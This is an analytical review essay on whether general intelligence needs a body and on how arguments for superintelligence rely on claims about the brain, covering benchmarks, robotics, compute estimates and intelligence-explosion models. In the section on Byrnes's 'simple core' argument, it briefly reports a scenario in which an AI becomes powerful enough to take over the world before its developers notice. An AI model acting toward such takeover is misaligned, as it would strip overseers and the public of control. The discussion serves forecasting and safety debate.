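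A system without a body has its best chance in mathematics, because a theorem about prime numbers isn't about anything a person can touch. Some researchers think even mathematics depends on the body. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematical ideas out of physical experiences such as collecting objects or moving along a path. They may be right about how people acquired these ideas, but Astra's score suggests that a system can use them very well without having had those experiences.

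Astra did less well on some ordinary computer work. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves typing commands; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These tasks don't require arms or legs, so it's hard to attribute its failures to the lack of a body. Astra's success at working out unfamiliar games also makes it harder to argue that it failed because it lacked common sense that a body teaches.

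Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from uneven results like these. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they think no single scale can rank every mind by it. A system can therefore make mistakes that few people would make and still be very intelligent overall. A high score on one type of task also doesn't show that a system is good at others.

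Their view also affects whether a test of general intelligence should include physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee, which a program without a robot can't do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it can be unfair to judge a system outside the conditions it depends on, such as a language model on a computer left in a desert without power. People would also fail most tests in the deep sea. If making coffee is part of the definition of general intelligence, it's true but not very interesting that general intelligence requires a body. The more important question is whether a system without a body would also be worse at planning, science or mathematics.

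### The argument that AGI is impossible

The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence and that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their main example of a bad test is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI examined 138 of the test's problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. Leading models scored above 70% on this test but only about 23% on a newer one built to prevent such leaks. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test's harder problems explain part of the gap.

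Leaked answers make models look better than they are. But correct solutions to some of the flawed problems were marked wrong, which makes models look worse, so the audit isn't simply evidence that AI companies exaggerate. ARC-AGI-3 is also harder to pass by memory, because a system must work out how each new environment works. Developers can still train a model on similar games, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that a test becomes less informative once companies compete to do well on it. That is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

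Their theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on test scores, is that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate mathematical model of it. They think no such model is possible for human intelligence, because it comes from a living organism in a natural and social world that keeps changing in new ways.

They express this through the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble that doesn't work this way. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average result of a round is:

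(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

That is an average gain of 5% a round, but a player who starts with $100 and has one good round and one bad one goes up to $150 and then down to $90. Her typical growth factor per round is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.95, so she loses about 5% a round. Over many rounds, almost every player loses money even though the average across players grows.

Developers train a machine learning model on examples and hope that later situations will resemble them. If new kinds of situations keep arising, good results in training don't guarantee good results afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can train a machine on an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

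They also answer two mathematical objections. The first is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They reply that there may be no training method that can find such a network, and that intelligence may not be a fixed function at all. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They accept that the brain is physical, but argue that nobody could measure everything a full simulation would need, which includes the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

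These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that AGI is impossible. A system can perform very well without a guarantee that it will. People also have to learn from the past in a changing world, and they are intelligent, so novelty alone can't make intelligence impossible. And engineers don't need a model of the brain to build a machine that does what the brain does, just as they didn't need to write down how a mathematician thinks before training Astra.

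Landgrebe and Smith also say that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, since illness and intoxication impair thinking. That is too strong, because S.M. kept a normal level of intelligence after losing her amygdala. Their argument also differs from the body claim, because if they are right, a machine with a body would be no more able to reach general intelligence than one without.

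### What language models know about the senses

An AI system without a body may reason well and still understand some concepts differently from people. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They used about 4,442 words that people had rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500. Some ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, had little to do with any particular sense. Others measured how much people experience the thing through each sense or by moving a particular part of the body.

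The researchers asked language models from OpenAI and Google to rate the same words and compared the answers with people's. The models agreed with people most on ratings that didn't involve the senses or movement, less on sensory ratings, and least on ratings about movement. For "football", for instance, a model might match people's ratings of how exciting it is more closely than their ratings of how much it involves the legs or the head.

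Models trained on images as well as text gave vision-related ratings closer to people's. This suggests that more kinds of data can close some of the gap without a whole body. But these models often differ from text-only models in size and other respects, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of images. The models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

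The pattern fits what Bedny and others found in blind people, who share much of sighted people's knowledge about appearances but miss some details. It supports the idea that a mind without a body would lack parts of some human concepts. But the study compared models with typical human ratings, so it measured how human-like their concepts are. A model could score poorly on that measure and still be excellent at chemistry.

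### Robots that can change a lightbulb

Progress with robots has been slower, though 2026 brought some impressive demonstrations. Rogers's *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* describes Gemini Robotics 2, which the company presented in late July. It controls a humanoid robot's legs, torso, arms and fingers together, whereas its predecessor worked mostly from the waist up. It can run several kinds of robot, from a pair of arms in a laboratory to the humanoid Apollo 2. Robots using it have fetched snacks on command, changed lightbulbs and tied knots.

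A successful demonstration doesn't show how often a robot would succeed in an unfamiliar house. Rogers writes that robots still struggle with everyday chores, though for decades they have reliably repeated exact movements in places people have arranged for them, such as car assembly lines. Carolina Parada, who runs robotics at Google DeepMind, says that older robots needed everything to be in the right place, sometimes to the millimetre, because they only repeated motions.

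Some robots can do backflips but have trouble making scrambled eggs. Kanishka Rao, an engineer on the DeepMind project, explains that a backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, while cooking requires it to understand the things it touches. An egg may slip or break, and each one behaves a little differently.

Roboticists have known for decades that tasks easy for a small child can be harder for machines than tasks difficult for adults. The results of 2026 support Brooks's view that sensing and movement are harder to build than reasoning. But his argument also suggested building sensing and movement first, and developers instead produced machines that are excellent at mathematics before robots that could reliably cook breakfast. So machines, at least, can reason well before they have good physical skills.

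Training without a body seems to help a system that later gets one. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots at work, so that the models could produce movements as well as words. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or surroundings, their robot succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. It could also follow instructions that required general knowledge, such as choosing a rock when asked for an improvised hammer.

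But the web data didn't teach the robot any new movements. The robot could apply the movements it had been shown in the recordings to more objects and in more situations, but it still had to be shown them first. Robots have improved considerably in the three years since, but the experiment illustrates the difference between knowing what a hammer is for and knowing how to swing one. A system without a body can learn what the hammer is for, which is useful to a robot, but has much more trouble learning the swing.

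Mitchell doubts that abstract reasoning and physical skill are so separate. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain among the common mistakes of AI researchers. Astra is very good at abstract reasoning while robots are still poor at handling eggs, which is evidence against her view. She could reply that the two abilities are connected in people, and that language models benefit from that connection through what people write.

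### Writing by people who had bodies

That reply is the best one defenders of embodiment have. Nearly all the text a language model is trained on was written by people who have been hungry, dropped things and bumped into them. A model may have learned from text that a glass will probably break on a stone floor, but that knowledge originally came from people who had dropped glasses.

In 2023, Durt, Froese and Fuchs developed this idea in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, a question from a real survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked about strange or unfamiliar experiences. It answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer was convincing, but the model had not lived through a pandemic. Durt and colleagues argued that it could write this because people use language in regular patterns,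 and those patterns carry part of the meaning. They compare language to a glove that living hands have shaped over time and that guides what each speaker can say; on this comparison, a language model has the glove without a hand.

*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who feeds all of Aristotle's works to a chatbot and has it answer questions as Aristotle. The chatbot may draw on more of Aristotle's writing than the researcher has read, but it still depends on what a living person once wrote. In the paper, machines don't count as bodies in the proper sense, but the physical work they do in processing language is still relevant to bodies.

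Given this objection, Astra's results show that a system doesn't need its own body to reason well, but leave open whether such reasoning could exist if nobody had ever had a body. A better test would be a system that became generally intelligent without any human data. AlphaZero did something like this in a narrow field, learning from games against itself instead of human games. But people gave it the rules, and a board game is far simpler than the real world.

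A second reply is that systems like Astra do have a kind of body, because they act through software and receive the results. Whether this counts depends on the definition, as it did for Fellous and colleagues. Congdon (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Tokenverse*, a personal blog post, concludes that AI agents are not embodied, though he is less certain than before. His main reason is that theories of embodied cognition treat the body as part of the thinking, whereas an agent's model and its environment are clearly separate. If tool use does count as embodiment, the body claim would rule out only systems that never act, and developers are already building systems that do.

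### Froese changes his mind

Tom Froese, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, now interprets language models very differently. He leads a research group on embodied cognition at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). According to OIST's *Tom Froese*, he founded the International Conference on Embodied Cognitive Science and edited the journal *Adaptive Behavior* for eight years. Some of his group's results fit poorly with common ideas about embodiment. In experiments with a device that lets people sense objects through touch, people didn't always perceive better when they moved voluntarily than when they were moved.

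In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Froese writes that language models use language in a way that embodiment theorists had long considered impossible for anything without the perspective of a living being. Researchers in his field call this perspective sense-making, meaning that things matter to an organism, as food matters to a hungry animal. In Froese's view, either the models are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or using language this well doesn't require sense-making.

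He chooses the first explanation and describes language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, whose embodiment depends on technology. He does so partly because the second would threaten a central claim of his field, that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. He also thinks the models have largely overcome the common-sense problem in practice, which makes it harder to insist that they have no minds.

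Froese's interpretation had changed more than the facts. The 2023 paper already accepted that machines could do many things Dreyfus had thought impossible, and it warned against assuming that humanlike behaviour requires a humanlike mind. That warning still seems right. If a machine can use language without sense-making, people may still depend on sense-making when they use language, as birds flap their wings although aeroplanes don't. So the second explanation does less damage to his field than Froese suggests.

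The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separates ability from experience more sharply. In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), he says AI agents can have extraordinary cognitive abilities without the beginnings of an inner life. He thinks consciousness depends on biology, including the large-scale rhythms of a nervous system.

A conversation with a chatbot can't settle whether it understands, because people are quick to see minds in things. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, observes that people describe AI systems as knowing and wanting things even when they know the systems have no inner life. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that people have always found it easy to imagine minds without bodies. These tendencies have no bearing on whether Astra solved a mathematics problem.

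Froese's field hasn't reached a consensus. OIST's *ECogS 2026* (2026), the page for the conference he chaired in November, lists among its main questions whether language models can be agents.

### Which versions of the body claim survive

AI systems without bodies have most weakened the claim that thinking stops without a body to support it. Astra has never had a body, but it can infer the rules of a game and correctly solve very hard mathematics problems, whether or not this counts as thinking.

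The idea that symbols mean nothing without a body is also hard to defend if it requires every system to have its own body. It is hard to explain how a model could use words correctly in so many different tasks if those words had no connection with the world. But that connection may come through the people who wrote the training text, so the results are consistent with a theory that requires bodies somewhere between the world and the model.

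Nobody has fairly tested the claim that intelligence needs a body to develop, because every broadly capable AI system has learned from human writing. The claim may be true of any mind that starts from nothing, but it would still be a weak obstacle for engineers, who can start from the large amount people have already written.

The most modest version of the claim, that a mind needs a body to be like a human mind, has the best support. The ratings Xu and colleagues collected suggest language models lack some of what people know from moving and sensing. Robots' trouble with eggs suggests some physical knowledge is hard to get from text. A machine that runs a kitchen or a laboratory by itself will need to get that knowledge some other way.

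## How do arguments for superintelligence use claims about the brain?

Arguments for superintelligence depend on claims about the brain to very different degrees, and none of the main ones depends on the claim that the older brain holds the neocortex back. The most common argument contrasts limited brains with machines, and almost none of its neuroscience is essential to it. The idea that intelligence has a simple core depends heavily on how the cortex works. Comparisons of computing power use the whole brain as the benchmark, and counting only the neocortex would barely change the result.

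### Limited brains and faster machines

Bostrom made the argument from biological limits in *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had made it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), and the researcher Kaj Sotala in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Its steps are roughly these:

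1. Biology limits how intelligent people can be.
2. Machines don't have those limits.
3. Engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person.
4. They can then improve it in ways that biology rules out for people.
5. So engineers can build a machine far more intelligent than any person.

Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles in that time. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. These ratios exaggerate the likely difference in thinking speed, because a neuron combines thousands of signals before it fires, which is much more than a processor does in one cycle. But even a small fraction of that speed difference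 would be a large advantage.

Even if the first two steps were false and no possible design reasoned better than a healthy human brain, engineers who had built a machine as able as an excellent scientist could run it 100 times as fast, so that it did a year's thinking in under four days. They could also make 10,000 copies, which at that speed would together do a million years of scientific thinking every year. So the argument still works without the first two steps if step 4 is only the claim that engineers can speed up a machine, copy it and give it more hardware.

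Speed and numbers can add only so much to intelligence. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that is faster than people or more numerous from superintelligence that is better in quality. Only the third kind needs a premise about brains, and the weak premise that human intelligence isn't the highest possible is enough. The claim that the brain outside the neocortex limits human intelligence would support this premise, but so do the size of the skull and the energy that neurons use.

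Sotala's list of machine advantages comes closest to the limit claim. It includes the ability to modify one's own motives, and it counts socially motivated thinking as a human handicap. This resembles the reading in which drives interfere with reasoning. But his argument doesn't depend on which part of the brain causes these handicaps, and machines would keep their other advantages even if the handicaps were harmless.

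In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the brain as evidence about how hard it is to raise intelligence. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and evolution enlarged it in a few million years without redesigning it from scratch. Yet humans can do far more than chimpanzees, including travel to the Moon. He took this as a sign that intelligence doesn't get steadily harder to increase as it approaches the human level. This premise concerns the whole brain, so its strength doesn't depend on whether the cerebellum and basal ganglia contribute to human intelligence. It is weaker if humans owe most of their advantage over chimpanzees to culture.

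The second step, that machines escape biology's limits, is only partly true. In the perspective article *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) argues that larger brains need disproportionately more white matter to connect their parts. He reports that human neurons have fewer ion channels, the pores that carry their electrical signals, than predicted by a rule that fits nine of ten mammal species. He thinks this saves energy for long-distance connections. He sees a parallel in AI, where moving data between processors also takes a lot of energy. But engineers can give a data centre millions of times the brain's 20 watts, so machines may face the same kind of limit at a much higher level.

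Wack also thinks that intelligence is a property of the whole brain and that loops between the cortex and the thalamus synchronise the brain's processing. If so, the human neocortex needs the thalamus, but an engineer could synchronise a machine with something simpler.

Most of the dispute should therefore be about step 3, whether engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person. If general intelligence requires a body, a program on a server will never get that far, and there will be nothing worth copying. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a recent version of the argument based on AI's own record instead of neuroscience. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects progress to speed up within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions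 of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. He could be wrong about the dates or the trend, but a discovery about the brainstem wouldn't count against his forecast.

### Kurzweil's larger neocortex

Kurzweil wants people to have some of the same advantages. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects tiny robots in the brain to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers during the 2030s. He thinks the neocortex consists of pattern recognisers, and the computers would supply more of them. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which he credits with making language, art and science possible, except that the skull would not limit the new expansion.

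In *How to Create a Mind*, Ray Kurzweil estimated that a person has about 300 million pattern recognisers of about 100 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons in total. Published averages for the human cortex range from 10 to 21 billion neurons, enough for only about 100 to 210 million recognisers. The error makes little difference to his plan to extend the neocortex artificially, since on his theory people with a smaller neocortex would gain even more from it.

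However, Kurzweil's plan would face a serious problem if the limit claim were true in the bottleneck sense. If the thalamus or basal ganglia already handled as much as they could, most of what the extra neocortex produced would have to wait. The scanning studies of multitasking mostly found a bottleneck inside the neocortex, but that could also limit the plan. For example, a million more recognisers for faces or melodies would not relieve a bottleneck in the frontal lobes. So the plan requires that the older parts not be a bottleneck, and that the extra capacity reach whichever part of the neocortex is one.

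Without his theory of the neocortex, there is little reason to expect that adding recognisers would make a person superintelligent. But if engineers could build an artificial neocortex good enough to extend a human mind, they could probably also use it in an independent machine. The machine's speed and the ability to copy it would then matter more than a connection to a brain.

### A simple core of intelligence

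The second argument is about how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. Byrnes makes it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he says there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. It can be set out like this:

1. Human intelligence comes mainly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex.
2. Researchers will eventually work out this algorithm or reinvent something similar.
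3. Once they have a version that does anything impressive, very little further research will turn it into superintelligence.
4. So a small group could create superintelligence suddenly.

Byrnes guesses that the research in step 3 would take between zero and about 30 person-years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by another group of forecasters, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. If he is right, one project could get far ahead of everyone else even if its AI never improved its own design. The AI might become powerful enough to take over the world before anyone, even at the company that built it, had used an earlier version for ordinary work. He tentatively estimates that artificial general intelligence is 5 to 25 years away.

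Byrnes expects such a short gap because a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. A language model can be useful while it is still fairly unintelligent, because it imitates people who knew what they were doing. A system that learned without imitation would be useless for most jobs until it was good at learning and planning in general, and he thinks it would then be close to superintelligence.

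Without step 1, the argument's premise about the brain, a powerful and simple algorithm would still be possible, but we would have much less reason to think one exists. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts that a single clever insight in software might produce superintelligence, as Bostrom suggests, but says that Bostrom gives no evidence that this is likely. The human cortex would be such evidence if Byrnes has described it correctly.

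The argument needs the weaker version of the separability claim, since researchers would have to build a reward system to replace the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it doesn't need the limit claim. A view "centred on the cortex" can also include other brain regions. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that defends a similar view, includes theories in which the basal ganglia act like a computer's central processor and learn to control the cortex.

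That essay describes an opposing camp that sees the brain as a messy collection of mechanisms, each evolved for its own job. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, belongs to that camp. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that evolution had filled the human mind with powerful tricks and shortcuts. His "iron law" is that whatever makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. If the mind works this way, a researcher who discovered only its general part would have something much less capable than a person.

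The experiments on rewired ferrets, whose hearing areas learned to process sight, are evidence against the extreme form of Tooby's view. But they don't prove that the shared algorithm is simple, and researchers might take a century to understand it.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the brain's complexity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 because building its software would require understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought that each discovery about the brain reveals more complexity, so progress in understanding it wouldn't keep accelerating, and that AI research was too slow to create an equivalent from scratch. Language models have since made that last approach much more promising, so machines could reach human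 level before 2045 even if Allen's claims about neuroscience are entirely correct.

### What people learn from one another

*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), bases an objection to superintelligence on how much people learn from one another. A newborn baby already has whatever learning algorithm the cortex uses, but it can't count to three. It will later learn to count because somebody invented numbers and other people passed them on. The essay argues that people are more capable than chimpanzees because they imitate one another, so useful discoveries outlive the people who made them. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, although a better system is simple enough for children to learn. Arctic explorers starved where the Inuit knew how to live.

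The essay concludes that data limits intelligence in both brains and machines. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go in days, but it could produce as many practice games as it needed. Experience is harder to get in the real world, where a machine would have to try things and fail. It might be almost impossible for a machine to become much more intelligent than the culture it learned from.

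This is a good objection to the idea that an algorithm by itself is enough. But the essay goes too far when it says that there is little or no difference in intelligence between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee. In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists raised chimpanzees in their homes, and one of the most famous, Viki, learned to say only about four words. She had access to human culture but could absorb very little of it. The essay's explanation would be that evolution gave people an instinct to imitate. If so, the instinct helps make the human brain good at learning. On Byrnes's account, it would come largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so these older parts of the brain would be raising human intelligence.

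Byrnes replies that humanity as a whole invented language, science and companies without any outside intelligence to teach it. If people were like current AI systems, he says, they would need something like angels to repeatedly step in, assign tasks and keep large projects on course. So his test for general intelligence is whether an AI could start a company by itself and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue.

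That reply shows that human brains can create a culture from nothing, but this took billions of people many thousands of years, so it doesn't show that one machine could do the same in a basement. Byrnes can partly answer this objection with the first argument. A million copies running at 100 times human speed would accumulate 100 million years of experience every year, and unlike people they could share what they learned directly. They could also start from everything people have written. But then most of the capability would no longer come from the simple core, and a million fast copies would need far more than a basement.

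### Language models as a rival

The success of language models is a problem for the simple-core argument. They have reached a high level of ability with a learning method that Byrnes considers different from the cortex's, so some abilities he might have expected to require the cortex's algorithm don't. Their progress also came in many steps, at large companies that spent enormous amounts of money, so it doesn't resemble a sudden discovery by a small group.

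Byrnes thinks language models will plateau before they reach general intelligence. In the December 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he predicted that they would keep getting more useful as tools without turning into something like a new species, able to run the world without people. He admitted that the plateau hadn't come yet. His more cautious reason for working on brain-like AI is that nobody knows which method will succeed, and few people are preparing for the brain-like one.

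The December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research* gives the same account of the danger, with what Byrnes calls minor updates. But in 2026 Astra solved nearly all of a research-level mathematics test, and another year without a plateau makes his prediction of one less convincing. This doesn't refute him, because Astra learned from human writing and he has always said that imitation can take a system a long way.

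If Byrnes is wrong about the plateau, his algorithm could still exist, but language models or their successors might become superintelligent before anyone finds it. They might even find it themselves. Superintelligence could still arrive suddenly, as Christiano expects, but the cause would be automated research rather than a simple core.

### Counting the brain's operations

A third kind of argument compares the computing power of brains and machines:

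1. The human brain performs a certain number of operations a second.
2. A computer that performed as many could do what the brain does, given the right software.
3. Computers that powerful are affordable, or soon will be.
4. Researchers will find the right software once they have the hardware.
5. So machines will soon match people, and better hardware will take them further.

Kurzweil relied on this kind of comparison in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The most careful estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and he considered anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible.

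One of his methods starts from synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. If each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons has 10,000 of them, the cortex has:

16 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses

Multiplying 16 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses per neuron gives 160 trillion synapses. This is close to the average of 164 trillion that Tang and colleagues (2001) estimated by examining samples of human neocortex under a microscope. The figure of 10,000 per neuron is less certain. Another common estimate is about 7,000, but it is used with a higher count of 21 billion neurons, which gives a total of 147 trillion.

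The cerebellum has over four times as many neurons as the cortex, but nearly all of them are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four main inputs each. Those inputs add 0.28 trillion synapses. That figure excludes the much larger Purkinje cells, which collect the granule cells' signals. A human cerebellum has roughly 15 million Purkinje cells, and a reasonable round figure for each is 200,000 inputs. For the rest of the brain, the table uses a generous estimate of as many synapses per neuron as in the cortex.

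| Part of the brain | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 16 billion | 10,000 | 160 trillion |
| Cerebellum, granule cells | 69 billion | 4 | 0.28 trillion |
| Cerebellum, Purkinje cells | 15 million | 200,000 | 3 trillion |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | 10,000 | 7 trillion |

The total is about 170 trillion synapses, of which the cortex has 94%. The Purkinje figures are rough, but doubling both of them would add only 9 trillion. So the cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons and perhaps 2% of its synapses. An estimate that weighted every neuron equally would make the cerebellum the most important part of the brain, while this one gives it almost no weight.

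If each synapse in the cortex passes on a signal about once a second, and a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate each signal, then imitating the cortex takes between 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. The number of operations per signal is uncertain by a factor of 100, whereas including everything outside the cortex raises the estimate by about 6%.

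Even 100 operations may be too few. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports a recent study which found that single human neurons have remarkable computing power compared with those of rodents, because of their sprawling branches and highly reactive synapses. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate one rat cortical neuron accurately. If a neuron is a small computer, counting synapses could badly underestimate the brain's computing power, at least as much in the neocortex as in other parts.

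Whether the neocortex produces thought on its own therefore makes almost no difference to this argument. If the thalamus, cerebellum and brainstem are all indispensable too, only slightly more hardware is needed. But although the brainstem's many specialised circuits would take few operations to run, engineers might have to work out each one separately to reproduce it in software.

The weak points of the argument are steps 2 and 4. A single Nvidia H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second, so by Carlsmith's central estimate one chip is roughly as powerful as a brain. But storing one byte for every synapse in the cortex would take 160 terabytes of fast memory, the amount on about 2,000 such chips. Carlsmith's estimate also assumes the right software, which he warned might be very hard to write.

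In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used his estimate to forecast when AI would transform the world. One of her calculations multiplied 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second by the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds in the first 30 or so years of a person's life. The result, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, is one guess at how much computing it would take to train a machine. Another calculation counted the operations performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history and gave about 10<sup>41</sup>. Her combined forecast gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

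Cotra's report is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 20 times as many as a human brain performs in childhood and youth. GPT-4 knew far more than any 30-year-old but was much worse at carrying out a long project. This shows how little can be concluded from matching the brain's operations alone, though it doesn't refute Cotra's forecast, because she had given the lifetime figure little weight.

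The argument depends on the brain as a benchmark for predicting when machines will match people. Researchers now need that benchmark less, because they can measure how a model improves with more computing power and data, and test directly whether it does a task as well as a person.

### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers tried to put the case for superintelligence in a form that philosophers could examine. He calls human-level machine intelligence AI, anything above that level AI+, and anything far above it AI++. For AI++, he has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Leaving out his qualifications about timing and about obstacles such as disasters, the argument is:

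1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers defends his first premise with an argument about the brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and that the emulation would be intelligent. This argument depends on physics and technology, not on which part of the brain does the thinking. It doesn't need the separability claim, because the emulation would include the hypothalamus, the brainstem and everything else. Engineers could also give the emulation a simulated body if it needed one. His second defence doesn't require copying a brain. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

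For the second premise, he relies on the idea that most methods of making something can be improved. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to have a much more intelligent child by trying harder. Ordinary engineering can be improved, so if it produces AI, better engineering should produce AI+. This argument doesn't depend on whether hunger, the thalamus or the size of the skull limits human intelligence.

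The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or nearly 14,000, after 100 generations. If each gain is instead nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level, however many generations follow. The argument depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and we can't determine that from any fact about the human brain.

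### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad disputes this third premise. He is willing to grant that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but objects to the claim that they will then improve very fast for a very long time. Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

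Bostrom's argument is more detailed. In his formula, the rate at which a machine's intelligence rises is:

rate of change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. If the machine supplies the effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that improvement becomes easier as the machine becomes more intelligent, so that recalcitrance is 1/*I*, where *I* is its intelligence. In his example, people also contribute a constant effort, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and then approaches infinity at 18 months.

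Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He assumed that the research effort behind these doublings had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad cites economists who found that a doubling took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Drug companies also got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Good ideas become harder to find once people have used the easy ones, and Thorstad thinks this would be true for machine researchers too.

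He also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. In 1960, when world population growth was accelerating, one model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed. Machine intelligence could also stop growing quickly if it meets physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms, or a bottleneck in a process that nobody can speed up. Amdahl's law applies here as it would to a slow thalamus, but Thorstad's bottlenecks are in chip factories and algorithms.

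His evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power is less convincing. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains, for instance in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. A chess player with a 400-point rating lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much, so linear progress in rating points is exponential progress in the odds of winning.

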